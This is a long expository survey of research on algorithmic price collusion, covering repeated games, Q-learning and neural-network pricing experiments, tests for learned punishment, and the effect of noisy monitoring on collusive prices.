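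Some strategies have best responses that no program can compute, however long it runs. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) identifies exactly which two-player games have such strategies when players care about their long-run average payoff. A seller that discounts the future can come close to the best response by planning a limited number of periods ahead, but with fifteen prices there are about 577 billion ten-period plans.

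But a cheat needs only a profitable deviation, not the best one. Burkov and Chaib-draa explain a shortcut for games with discounting, the one-shot deviation principle. A set of strategies is subgame-perfect exactly when no player can gain, after any history, by departing from its strategy once and then returning to it. If both sellers use the grim trigger and can choose from 15 prices, each has 14 alternatives in each of two states, so it needs at most 28 comparisons to tell whether a profitable deviation exists. The calculation is easy for a seller that knows its rival's program, although trained pricing agents sometimes miss profitable deviations.

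### Exploiting a learning algorithm

A rival that learns is harder to plan against, because every price a seller charges changes the rival's later behavior. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) studied this problem in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* for a standard learning method called multiplicative weights. The learner adds up what each action would have earned so far and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^(η × total), where η sets the speed of learning. If η is 0.1 and one price would have earned 10 more in total than another, the learner is about 2.7 times as likely to charge it.

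The opponent, called the optimizer, knows the learner's rule and both players' payoffs. Assos and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, every polynomial-time optimizer falls short of the best possible total payoff on some games by at least cT over T rounds, where c is a positive constant. The loss per round therefore does not shrink toward zero as T grows. They start from a version of the travelling salesman problem in which all distances are 1 or 2, and design a game where a good sequence of actions reveals a short tour. The loss per round may be small, since the tour problem is only known to be hard to approximate within a factor of about 535/534.

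*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended the result to all deterministic "mean-based" learners that adjust at a suitable rate. Mean-based learners rarely choose an action whose total payoff has fallen far behind another's. The optimizer fails even if it can randomise in every round. In the paper's game, it gains reward by "activating" points in a network and then "harvesting" them, but activating two linked points triggers alarms that limit its reward. To get a large reward, it must therefore find a large set of points with no links between them, which is another NP-hard problem.

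These are worst-case results for games with many actions. Assos and colleagues cite efficient methods for easier cases, namely games with two actions per player and learners with little memory. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, giving the best reply to the learner's current behavior is nearly optimal. Pricing is not zero-sum, because both sellers gain from higher prices. The theorems also do not directly cover the Q-learning programs common in pricing experiments, which explore at random and learn only from the profit at the price they charged.

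As with automata, a seller may find a modest gain without finding the largest one. In the example market, a seller facing a multiplicative-weights learner can charge 5.64 in every period. The learner's prices settle near 5.41, its best reply to that price, and the seller earns about 18.86 per period, slightly more than the competitive profit of 18.78.

### Small programs and known endings

Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that limits on memory can make cooperation possible in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, where backward induction would otherwise rule it out. A program that cooperates for 999 rounds and defects in the thousandth has to count the rounds, which uses up states. The players can make this harder by following a complicated sequence of cooperation and defection, so that a rival's program has no states left for a late defection. According to *Finitely Repeated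 Games with Finite Automata*, almost any payoffs above the minimax levels become possible in long two-player games if at least one automaton's size grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds.

Cooperation can break down, however, if players prefer programs with fewer states. Burkov and Chaib-draa describe a model by Dilip Abreu and Ariel Rubinstein in which players have this preference when two programs earn the same. Two sellers using the grim trigger never reach the state that starts a price war, so either could delete that state and earn just as much with a program that always charges 7.5. The other could then cut its price without being punished.

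Maymin argues that computational hardness protects competition, but the argument leaves out the computational limits of the seller who cheats. According to Lemma 6, a profitable and undetectable price cut exists, but a seller with limited computing power also has to find it. If every seller is a fast program, high prices can last despite a profitable deviation, as long as none of the programs can find it. More computing power would help sellers find such cuts and detect their rivals' cuts, so it could raise or lower prices.

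## Do learning algorithms detect and punish price cuts?

In the best-known experiments with learning algorithms, each program observes the price its rival charged last period, so monitoring is perfect and no seller has to infer a price cut from its own sales. These experiments therefore cannot settle whether price cuts are hard to detect, but they can test whether programs that learn only by trial and error come to respond to cuts in a way that makes cutting unprofitable. Researchers still disagree about whether the programs learn to do this.

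### High prices from trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set two Q-learning programs against each other in a simulated market with logit demand. A seller who charges p against a rival's price r sells

e^((2 − p)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p)/0.25) + e^((2 − r)/0.25) + 1)

units, and each unit costs 1 to make. The Nash price is about 1.47, at which each seller earns 0.223 per period. At the joint-profit price of about 1.93 each earns 0.338. The programs choose from 15 equally spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Each table has 225 rows, one for each pair of prices last period. The discount factor δ is 0.95, far above the 0.4 or so that a grim trigger would need to support the joint-profit price.

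The programs price almost entirely at random at first, and the chance of a random price then falls steadily. In the experiment that Calvano and colleagues describe most fully, that chance is 67 per cent after 100,000 periods and 2 per cent after a million. A session ends when the preferred price in every row of both tables has stayed the same for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions reached that point, after between 400,000 and several million periods.

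Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' success by profit gain, which is 0 at the Nash profit and 100 per cent at the maximum joint profit. The gain averaged between 70 and 90 per cent across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration rates, and was 85 per cent in the main experiment. It fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate.

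High prices alone do not show collusion in the economist's sense, since the programs may never have learned that a price cut would be profitable. But the effect of patience suggests that retaliation mattered. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor δ to 0.35, so that future punishment mattered little, the profit gain dropped to 16 per cent, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from rounding the Nash price up to the next price on the list. Programs with no memory of past prices also charged close to the Nash price.

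### The impulse-response test

Calvano and colleagues used an impulse-response test to look for punishment directly. They took pairs of programs that had finished learning and forced one program in each pair to cut its price for a single period, to the best reply to its rival's last price. Both programs followed their own tables again from the next period on.

On average, the rival lowered its price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back to their old level, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut lowered the discounted profit of the program that made it. Other price cuts were also almost always unprofitable, lowering discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average. Calvano and colleagues interpreted the pattern as reward and punishment, closer to Abreu's short price wars than to a grim trigger, which they never observed. Under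 constant random exploration, a grim trigger would soon have left both programs in a price war that only further exploration could end.

When both programs had settled at a price of 1.78, the rival responded to a cut by dropping its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. After a small cut, both programs therefore went below the price that the first program had cut to. Calvano and colleagues argued that this "overshooting" makes sense as punishment but is hard to explain if the pair is merely a stable system returning to equilibrium.

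The argument depends on such a system responding similarly to nearby prices. But a Q-learning algorithm updates its table one cell at a time, so the row for a rival's price of 1.74 may look nothing like the row for 1.78. Calvano and colleagues also found that away from the long-run prices, the average response barely varies and is fairly competitive. Even a small departure from those prices would therefore tend to lead the pair to a row with a low price, whether or not that price works as a punishment.

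### A price war that deters only one seller

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined a version with only two prices, the Nash price and the joint-profit price. Each program then has four states and 16 possible strategies, few enough to check all 256 combinations. Three of them can be equilibria. Both programs may always charge the low price, both may use the grim trigger, or both may use "win-stay, lose-shift", which charges the high price if the two prices matched last period and the low price otherwise.

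In 1,000 simulated runs, 41 per cent ended in win-stay, lose-shift and 2.4 per cent in the grim trigger. The other 57 per cent or so reached no equilibrium with a punishment, and most of them reached no equilibrium at all. By the end, both programs were charging the high price about three-quarters of the time, so some of the high prices must have occurred without a collusive equilibrium.

den Boer and colleagues also explain why punishment takes so long to learn. A rival that prices at random does not react to anything, so while exploration is frequent the best a program can do is to ignore past prices. With their settings, win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only once the chance of a random price falls below 29 per cent, which takes about 12,300 periods. Hardly any pair adopted it before then.

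They then built a pair of strategies that passes the impulse-response test without being an equilibrium. Call the sellers A and B:

- A charges the low price only if it alone charged the low price last period.
- B charges the low price only if A alone charged the low price last period.

Suppose A and B are both charging the high price and the experimenter forces A to cut once. Both charge the low price in the next period, then return to the high price. A loses from the cut if δ is above 0.27, so the record looks like a deviation, a punishment and a return to cooperation. But A never reacts when B cuts, so B could charge the low price forever and earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.338.

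Forcing B to cut its price would expose this particular pair, so the example is less damaging if the experimenter tests both sellers. Even then, a one-period cut is only one of many possible deviations, and the test cannot rule out that a longer one would be profitable. Den Boer and colleagues could check every strategy with two prices, but with 15 prices the number of strategy pairs has 530 digits, which is far too many to check.

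Some programs learn rules that are easily recognisable as punishment. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* reports that the most successful Q-learners in a simplified market adopted win-stay, lose-shift, as den Boer's did. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a program, trained against copies of itself and then frozen, that responds to a rival's deviation by charging the one-round Nash price. Both kinds of program detect a price cut in the sense that their next price depends on whether the rival has made one. It is harder to tell whether the same is true of the much larger tables in the original experiment.

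### An audit of 1,024 pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the original market with 15 prices, then switched learning off and examined the finished tables. The collusion index, which places the average price on a scale from the Nash price (0) to the joint-profit price (1), averaged 0.668. This agrees with the earlier result, since two sellers who both charge the corresponding price of about 1.775 capture 86 per cent of the possible gain in profit.

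| Test on the frozen programs | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one program to cut its price for one period | The rival's price falls in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs, and 1,006 pairs return to their old prices |
| Force one program to raise its price for one period | The rival's price falls in 960 of 1,024 pairs, to about 1.51 |
| Start each pair from all 225 states | In 914 pairs every state leads to the same long-run prices |
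| Match each program with a grim trigger | 1,577 of 2,048 programs undercut it within four periods |
| Match programs from different training runs | The collusion index falls from 0.669 to 0.134 |
| Compute the most profitable deviation | Average gain of 17.5 per cent |

One of den Boer and colleagues' objections was that the original averages might hide sessions with quite different patterns. The first result answers this objection because the drop and return occur in almost every pair, though their cause is still disputed.

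A seller that raises its price helps its rival, so a price war in response is an odd way to protect collusion. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already observed this reaction to price rises. They also found that programs may settle on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and punish departures from those. Responding to an earlier version of Epivent and Lambin's paper, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Algorithmic collusion* that a grim trigger also punishes any departure, upward or downward. They still found it puzzling that programs learn to do this by trial and error.

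That reply is right as game theory, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept it. But the price-rise test still shows that the programs detect when the last pair of prices was not the usual one, and that their response does not depend on whether the change helped or hurt them. Calvano and colleagues had found something similar. When both programs departed from the usual prices at once, much the same price war followed as when only one did.

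The return to high prices is also weak evidence. Two fixed tables with one period of memory always produce the same next pair of prices from a given pair, so the sequence must eventually repeat from any starting point. In 89 per cent of the pairs of tables, every sequence ends in the same cycle or resting point, so prices would return to it after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had noticed this too, in 92 per cent of their sessions, but took it as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation.

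Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared the trained pairs with untrained pairs that used tables of random numbers. The random pairs returned to their earlier prices after 70 per cent of forced cuts. Trained pairs returned after 99 per cent, and took about five periods instead of 14. Training therefore makes the return faster and more reliable, and usually leads to a higher price, but prices can return without a learned punishment. The small memory does not rule out punishment, because the same 225 rows can hold a grim trigger, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed by writing one in by hand.

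The match against a grim trigger tested whether the programs themselves respond to a credible threat. The opponent began at a cooperative price and would have kept it unless undercut, but 77 per cent of the programs undercut it almost at once, which set off a permanent price war. This does not necessarily mean that the threat of punishment has no effect on them.

That conclusion is too strong, because each pair of programs had settled on its own prices. Most programs had probably seldom encountered the opening prices late in training, so the test may partly measure how they respond to unfamiliar prices.

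### Strangers do not collude

The same unfamiliarity appears when separately trained programs compete with each other. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs, and four-fifths of the price increase disappeared. Pairing programs that had settled at the same price did not reduce this drop.

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, earlier reached the same result in a version with 20 prices. They attribute it to overfitting, meaning that each program's table suits only the rival it trained with. Calvano and colleagues had paired their trained programs with new rivals and let them keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, then regained most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

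Re-matched programs still observe each other's prices perfectly, but the new pair has no set of prices that both programs' tables would leave unchanged. To collude, these programs therefore need a shared history as well as good monitoring. The shared history serves as the common understanding that the folk theorem assumes.

Programs may not need to monitor each other to collude. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that collusion survived re-matching when they restricted what the programs could condition on. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the restriction that worked let each program see only its own last price. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) showed that programs can learn reward and punishment schemes that do not depend on the rival's actions, because a program that deviates punishes itself. A price war after a forced cut therefore does not prove that the rival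 detected the cut.

### How a cut can fail and a longer plan succeed

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the original profit calculation and found the one-period cut unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. On average, the cut gained 0.035 immediately and lost 0.208 afterwards, in discounted terms. They then held each partner's table fixed and found the best response using dynamic programming, which works backwards from the value of future states. This response raised discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. Both programs were already giving their best response in only one pair.

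The two results differ because of what the cheating program does after the cut. In the impulse-response test, that program goes back to setting prices from its own table, which may respond to the cut as badly as the rival's does. Calvano and colleagues observed that after a small cut the cheating program lowers its price further, and remarked that it seems to take part in its own punishment.

Suppose that in the example market, with Nash and joint-profit prices of 5.33 and 7.5, the rival follows these rules:

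- If both sellers charged 7.5 last period, or both charged 4, it charges 7.5.
- If the other seller charged between 5 and 7, it charges 6.5.
- If the other seller alone charged 4, it charges 4.

A program cuts its price from 7.5 to 5.875 and earns 23.77 that period instead of 21.13. Following its own table, it then charges 4 for two periods before returning to 7.5. It earns 18.75 in the first of these periods, when the rival charges 6.5, and 15 in the second, when both charge 4. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, the cut lowers the program's total discounted profit by 5.1.

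The rival's response deters a seller that would make mistakes after cutting its price, but not one that plans ahead. A seller that knew the rival's rules would cut to 5.875 and then hold its price at 5.625. The rival would stay at 6.5, and the seller would earn 21.39 in every later period, more than the 21.13 it earned under collusion. Its total discounted profit would rise by 1.8 per cent.

If a program could profit from a longer series of deviations from the strategy in its table, the one-shot deviation principle implies that a single deviation must also be profitable in some state. If none is profitable at the usual prices, the profitable one must be in a state the two programs no longer visit. Once exploration has faded, neither program reaches such states often enough to correct its table. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) likewise concludes that Q-learning sellers never learn the value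 of undercutting.

The best deviation is easy to find with the rival's complete table, as it is against any single known automaton. A competing firm would not normally have that table, so it would have to experiment with live prices to find the best deviation.

The audit also conflicts with a claim in the 2020 paper. Calvano and colleagues reported that both programs were playing a best response at their long-run prices in about half the sessions, with an average loss of only 0.2 per cent, and concluded that even a clever opponent could hardly exploit them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe this calculation covered only single departures after which the program returned to its own table. If so, both sets of figures can be correct, but the conclusion about clever opponents does not follow from them.

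Differences in training explain part of the gap. The audit trained most pairs for a fixed two million periods and reset them at intervals. Five more pairs, trained until they met the original stopping rule, left an average gain of 10.4 per cent. That is a small sample, though the other tests on it gave similar results.

All of these results concern Q-tables in one simulated market. The number of prices also matters. With 100 prices instead of 15, the audit's collusion index fell to 0.24, equivalent to a profit gain of roughly 37 per cent. Calvano and colleagues, however, still found a profit gain of 70 per cent with 100 prices. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) found little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in actual pricing.

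### Genuine and spurious collusion

In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues conceded that some learning algorithms reach high prices without colluding. They called collusion genuine if sellers avoid price cuts because rivals would retaliate, and spurious if sellers miss a chance to earn more. They argued that the difference depends largely on how the algorithms explore.

The test market has two identical products, a unit cost of 1 and customers who pay at most 2. One group of programs explored at random, as in 2020. Another group did not explore at random and started with unrealistically high values in their tables. When a price earns less than its table entry, such a program lowers that entry and tries another price, until the entries match what it actually earns.

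With random exploration, programs without memory nearly always ended at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Those that remembered the last pair of prices also competed when δ was low, but earned more than 80 per cent of the monopoly profit when it was high. Programs with inflated starting values charged high prices even without memory or with δ close to zero, conditions under which punishment could not have deterred price cuts. Impulse-response tests showed retaliation by the randomly exploring programs with memory and a high δ, but none by programs that could not have used it to deter price cuts.

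The high prices vanish when the programs have no memory or give no weight to future profits, which is good evidence that the programs' responses to each other affect the price. Too little exploration alone would not easily explain this. But it does not show that the responses are strong enough to deter a seller that plans several periods ahead from cutting its price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore describe the deterrence as incomplete, since it is genuine for a one-period cut but spurious for the most profitable deviation. That description fits both papers' results better than calling the deterrence simply genuine or spurious.

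### Neural networks

A neural network can generalise from one price to similar ones, so it does not need to visit every cell of a table. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied soft actor-critic programs in the same logit market. Each program has one network that estimates the value of a price and another that chooses prices from a continuous range. The program explores more where its estimates are uncertain.

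These programs can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for Q-learning. If a period lasts an hour, 50,000 periods is still nearly six years. The average profit gain over 100 runs was about 30 per cent, less than the gain of about 40 per cent that two sellers would earn by pricing at random.

Frick applied the impulse-response test to each program and found that a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 36 per cent of cases. In those cases the rival cut its price for about one period, and then both raised their prices step by step, matching each other. Of these unprofitable cuts, 83 per cent were also unprofitable when repeated for five periods. Frick did not compute the best possible deviation or re-match the programs, so the audit's harder tests remain to be done.

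The share of unprofitable cuts is hard to interpret without the price level. It was even higher, at 41 per cent, after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash price and there was little to gain by cutting. In the remaining cases the gains were typically hundredths of a per cent, but Frick averages them over 100 periods, so a gain of 0.01 per cent equals 1 per cent of one period's profit.

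In one run that Frick examined in detail, the response depended on the size of the deviation. Prices returned to their high level after a small deviation, but after a large one they settled near the Nash price and stayed there. This is closer than the Q-tables' nearly uniform reaction to what a seller would need to discourage serious cheating.

Algorithms that learn faster do not always learn to punish price cuts. Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another common method for training neural networks. Its profit gain passed 80 per cent in about 5,000 periods, but the programs charged high prices whatever their rivals did.

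In a different market, PPO programs did learn to retaliate. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, had two programs each sell 100 units of the same asset within ten periods. Every sale lowers the market price for both, so together they do best by selling slowly and evenly, but each can gain by selling early. In all ten training runs, both programs had lower trading costs than in the Nash equilibrium.

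Each program observes only the market price and its own past actions, not the other's trades. But the price contains almost no random noise, so a program's own sales and the change in price reveal what the other sold. Koulouris and Campajola trained a new program to find a profitable deviation from the usual schedule, then forced one of the original programs to make the first trade of that deviation. From the next period, the other original program sold faster, which pushed the price down while the deviator still had units to sell. In every run, whichever program deviated, the deviator lost more from this response than it had gained by deviating.

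This is the clearest case here of programs inferring a deviation from market data and responding in a way that deters it, though they need only a subtraction to infer it. Like the impulse-response test, it is limited because the deviator returns to its learned behavior after one forced trade. The punisher could also have sold its remaining units in more profitable, less punitive ways, so its response is a learned habit rather than a threat that a profit-maximising seller would carry out.

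Koulouris and Campajola also describe an attempt by Sivachandran and Paleja to train programs not to retaliate. Their method, CURB, penalizes programs for changing their behavior in response to past actions and trains them on artificial experiences in which deviations go unpunished. Both retaliation and collusion declined in pricing and quantity games. This suggests that retaliation helped keep prices up, but the artificial experiences also directly teach programs that undercutting is profitable, and that alone could lower prices.

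## What happens to learned high prices when rivals' prices are hidden?

Koulouris and Campajola's trading programs could work out each other's sales by subtraction because the market price contained almost no noise. If competition is protected when price cuts are hard to detect, adding noise should weaken punishment and lower prices. Researchers have tested this with firms that choose how much to produce and with traders in a financial market.

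### A noisy market price

Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, put Q-learning programs in a version of Green and Porter's market. Two firms make the same product at no cost, and the market price is

d − (firm 1's output + firm 2's output).

The strength of demand, d, is 290 or 310 with equal chance in each period, and neither firm observes it. Competing firms would each produce 100 units and earn 10,000 on average. To maximise their joint profit, they would each produce 75 units and earn 11,250. A firm deviates by producing more than its share, which lowers the price for both. Each program chooses from 15 outputs between 70 and 105, has a discount factor δ of 0.95, and receives only last period's market price as input.

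The profit gain averaged 76 per cent over 1,000 sessions, equivalent to a profit of about 10,950 per firm. For comparison, Calzolari and colleagues also ran the market with visible outputs, with steady demand, and with a wider spread of demand.

| Profit gain | Demand always 300 | Demand 290 or 310 | Five demand levels, 250 to 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs see both firms' outputs | 84.2% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
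| Programs see only the market price | 89.6% | 76.3% | 71.9% |

Hiding outputs therefore lowers the profit gain by 3.5 percentage points with two demand levels and by 12.5 with five. Calzolari and colleagues estimate that poor monitoring lowers it by more, about 9 and 17 points, because they also count the advantage that price-only programs have when demand is steady. That advantage probably comes from the size of the table, which has 37 rows when the program sees only the price and 225 when it sees both outputs. It cannot come from better monitoring, because nothing is hidden when demand is steady. The 17-point estimate is rougher because the five-level market had 27 possible outputs, while the steady-demand figures come from the market with 15.

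Monitoring in this experiment was only mildly imperfect. Suppose both firms are meant to make 75 units each, so that the price is either 160 or 140, depending on demand. If one makes 77.5, the price is 157.5 or 137.5, neither of which can occur when both comply. Only an expansion of exactly 20 units can be mistaken for weak demand, and only when demand is strong. The five-level market has the same weakness, since its demand levels are 25 apart. In practice, the programs' outputs vary with the last price, so a wider range of prices is normal, but a rival's expansion would still often be clear from the price.

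### A low price that nobody caused

The programs cannot copy Green and Porter's price wars exactly. A program that remembers only one period cannot track how long a war has lasted, and the low price during the war would trigger another one. The average strategy across the 1,000 sessions avoids this cycle. Each firm raises its output after a low price, but the increase is small enough that the next price is somewhat higher. The firms respond less strongly to that price, and output returns to its old level over several periods.

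Weak demand triggers the same response as a rival's expansion, as in Green and Porter's model. This is fairly good evidence that the programs had learned about each other. Demand is drawn independently each period, so last period's price doesn't help predict current demand, and a firm that cared only about current profit would have no reason to react to it unless it expected its rival to react.

Calzolari and colleagues confirmed the reaction by forcing one program to increase its output for a period. The rival increased its output too, more strongly when demand was low, because the resulting price was too low for weak demand alone to explain. They did not compute the most profitable deviation, so these programs may be as easy to exploit as the ones that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso audited. The individual strategies also varied widely from session to session, and the smooth price war appears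 only in their average.

### When more information makes learning harder

A larger or noisier market is harder both to monitor and to learn. Several of the variations help separate these effects. Programs that remembered two past prices had a profit gain of 75.7 per cent, almost the same as with one, but with three it fell to 64.5 per cent. Worse detection cannot explain the drop, because more history gives a firm more evidence about its rival. But the table grows from 37 rows with one remembered price to 50,653 with three, and Calzolari and colleagues suspect that this slowed the learning.

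Results with more than two firms point the same way. The profit gain was 72.7 per cent with three firms and 66.6 per cent with four, the latter about 10 points lower than with two. In the 2020 pricing experiment, where each program saw every rival's price, the gain fell by 29 points between two sellers and four. With four sellers, a program that sees each rival separately needs a table with 50,625 rows, whereas one that sees only the market price needs about 65 if each firm still has 15 outputs. This hints that much of the decline in the 2020 experiment came from the size of the table, though the two games also differ in other ways. Evidence on larger markets is limited because, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes, almost all research on algorithmic collusion is about duopolies.

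### Traders hidden by noise

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) varied the noise over a much wider range. In their market, two speculators know what an asset will be worth at the end of the period, and each decides how much to order. Noise traders add a random order with standard deviation σᵤ. Other investors ignore news about the asset and buy less as the price rises, and ξ measures how strongly they respond. A market maker sees total orders and sets the price.

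In the main simulations ξ is 500, so the price is roughly the asset's average value plus total orders divided by 500. Suppose the asset is worth 1 more than average. If the speculators compete, each orders 167 units, and together they raise the price by 0.67 and earn 55.6 each. If they act as a cartel, each orders 125 and earns 62.5. Speculators in this market therefore collude by trading less, and any one of them can cheat by placing a larger order.

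The speculators are Q-learning programs that receive the previous price, the previous asset's value and the current asset's value, but not each other's orders. Dou and colleagues stopped each session once the strategies had stayed unchanged for a million periods. This took between 20 million and 50 billion periods, or between eight months and 1,600 years at one trade a second.

Profits stayed above the competitive level at every noise level tested. As noise rose, the profit gain fell and then rose, because high profits had different causes at low and high noise.

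### Low noise: a learned price trigger

With σᵤ at 0.1, the profit gain was about 75 per cent, and the price revealed total orders almost exactly. Dou and colleagues explain how the programs come to use the price as a trigger:

1. Early on, both programs order at random, and large orders earn the most against a random rival.
2. As exploration fades, both place large orders. The price moves strongly with the asset's value, profits are poor, and the table entries for large orders fall.
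3. Small orders eventually have the highest entries in the rows where the last price moved only moderately. If both programs then order little, the next price also moves moderately, so they stay in those rows and the entries rise.
4. In rows where the last price moved strongly, large orders still look best. A sharp price movement therefore sets off aggressive trading.

To test the trigger, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected order that neither program had placed. When it was 0.25 per cent of a typical speculator's order, neither program reacted. At 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent, both programs traded more aggressively by similar amounts for about two periods. They reacted in much the same way when one speculator cheated.

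The most informative test removed the last price from the programs' inputs. Noise, assets and the learning rule stayed the same, but the profit gain dropped to zero. The programs also earned less when they gave less weight to future profits, as expected if punishment sustains the collusion.

### High noise: a shared learning error

With σᵤ at 100, the programs still earned well above the competitive level, but neither reacted to an unexpected order or to a rival's cheating. A speculator that cheated for a period gained from it and suffered no retaliation. Changing the weight on future profits made little difference. Dou and colleagues attribute the high profits to a bias they call over-pruning:

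1. Sometimes the noise traders happen to buy when the speculator buys, and the price moves against it. A large order then does especially badly.
2. The program lowers its estimate for large orders and switches to smaller ones. It rarely tries the large order again, so the estimate stays too low.
3. When noise works in the speculator's favour, the estimate becomes too high. But the program then keeps using that order, and further experience corrects the mistake.
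4. Large orders are more exposed to noise, so the programs abandon them more often. Both end up trading cautiously, and each benefits from the other's caution.

For the example asset, each speculator orders about 146 units at a profit gain of 75 per cent. The largest order available to it, about 171, would raise its expected profit by roughly 2, but the random part of the profit on that order has a standard deviation of 34. Each new result has a fixed weight of 1 per cent in the program's estimate, so older results lose weight and the noise never averages out completely. The estimate keeps fluctuating by about 2.4, which is more than the increase in profit the program would have to detect.

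More noise strengthens this bias, so profits rise again. Dou and colleagues call the two mechanisms collusion through "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". Collusion through "artificial stupidity" is spurious in the terms used for the pricing experiments.

### How much noise stops the punishment?

Price triggers dominated up to a σᵤ of about 2.7, and the learning bias dominated from about 20. Cheating was still fairly easy to detect at a σᵤ of 20. If a speculator raised its order from 146 to 171, the extra 25 units would be 1.25 standard deviations of the noise. The simple averaging test used for the example market, with the same error rates, would need about six periods of these larger orders to detect the change. At a σᵤ of 100, it would need about 140.

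The programs thus stopped punishing well before the evidence ran out, probably in part because they remember only one period. Dou and colleagues report that longer price histories or past order flows strengthened collusion through price triggers. In the output experiment, remembering a third price had the opposite effect, so extra memory can improve monitoring or hinder learning, depending on the market.

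The other parameter that separates the two mechanisms is ξ. When Dou and colleagues lowered it to 5, the price trigger disappeared even at a σᵤ of 0.1. They attribute this to the market maker paying more attention to the asset's true value, which forces speculators to trade cautiously and makes prices less informative. That reasoning holds when ξ is small enough, but it hardly applies to this simulation, because their pricing formula gives the market maker's estimate of that value a weight of only 0.4 per cent in the price when ξ is 5. A simpler explanation is that orders shrink a hundredfold while the noise stays the same. Relative to orders, a σᵤ of 0.1 is then as large as a σᵤ of 10 was before, and 10 lies between the two regimes.

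### Later tests

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested Q-learning traders by copying a running market and forcing one trader to deviate in the copy, with the same random draws in both. At ordinary noise levels, the traders had moved 86 per cent of the way from competitive to cartel trading. The rival did not react to the deviation, which earned the deviating trader an extra 23 per cent of one period's competitive profit. Traders set to maximise only current profit traded even less, so the threat of punishment cannot have held them back.

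These results support the over-pruning account. The evidence is less favourable to Dou and colleagues' finding that no small deviation was worthwhile at low noise. Tran and Yu did find a response in that case, but it was too weak to make cheating unprofitable.

They also removed the learning problem by telling a language model to punish cheating. The model responded to cheating when it could see the other traders' orders. When it saw only total order flow, it raised false alarms, its response to cheating was indistinguishable from zero, and cheating was profitable. This is the clearest evidence that noise itself can defeat punishment, although an agent better at statistics might have made more use of the same data.

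Other experiments give a mixed picture:

- *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) had two programs sell the same asset at several noise levels. They reached better-than-competitive results more easily when noise was minimal.
- Koulouris and Campajola found in earlier work that such results were more frequent and lasted longer when programs could see past prices and their own past trades. Making programs respond more strongly to the current price alone did not have this effect.
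- *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) hid rivals' prices from groups of three and five neural-network sellers. Prices and profits were about the same as when the sellers could see them.
- *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) found signs of punishment in two markets with low demand, but none in a market with medium demand and large cost differences. Bids were above the competitive level in all of them, and the paper attributes the unpunished ones to market power created by the network.

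### Does harder detection bring competitive prices?

Hiding rivals' prices restores competition when punishment is the only thing keeping prices up. Removing the last price from the low-noise trading market eliminated the extra profit, and the milder noise in the output experiment reduced it. But noise that hides a rival's cheating also hides from a seller how much it could earn by cheating. The prediction that harder detection restores competition depends on sellers still recognising a profitable cut, which the trading programs failed to do at high noise.

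Better learning could therefore make a noisy market more competitive. Tran and Yu removed the over-pruning bias by letting programs also learn from what they would have earned from orders they did not place. Learning this way requires much more information about the market than ordinary Q-learning does.

None of this tests Maymin's claim that detection is computationally hard. In both the output market and the trading market, firms sell a single product or asset, and one random number each period obscures what the rival did. A firm can use all the available evidence by averaging its observations and comparing the result with a threshold. A test of his claim would need a market with many hidden demand conditions.

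## Can prices stay high when nobody monitors anybody?

When noise was high, the traders that Dou and colleagues studied kept their profits high although neither reacted when the other cheated. Sellers can also end up charging well above the Nash price in markets with little or no noise, without monitoring or threatening each other. In most of the known cases, a seller could earn more by cutting its price but never learns this, so its rivals don't need to detect price cuts.

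### Price experiments that fall into step

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Frontiers*, gave two sellers a standard program for running price experiments. For each price, the program adds a bonus, √(2 ln t / n), to the average profit so far, where t is the number of periods and n is how often it has tried that price. It then charges the price with the highest total. Each program receives data only on its own profit and treats any effect of the rival's price as noise.

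Each seller has no costs and sells a quantity of 0.48 − 0.9 × its own price + 0.6 × its rival's price, so the Nash price is 0.4 and the joint-profit price is 0.8. After two million periods, prices were statistically indistinguishable from 0.4 when profits contained a lot of random noise, and from 0.8 when they contained very little. A single firm that owned both products found 0.8 at every noise level.

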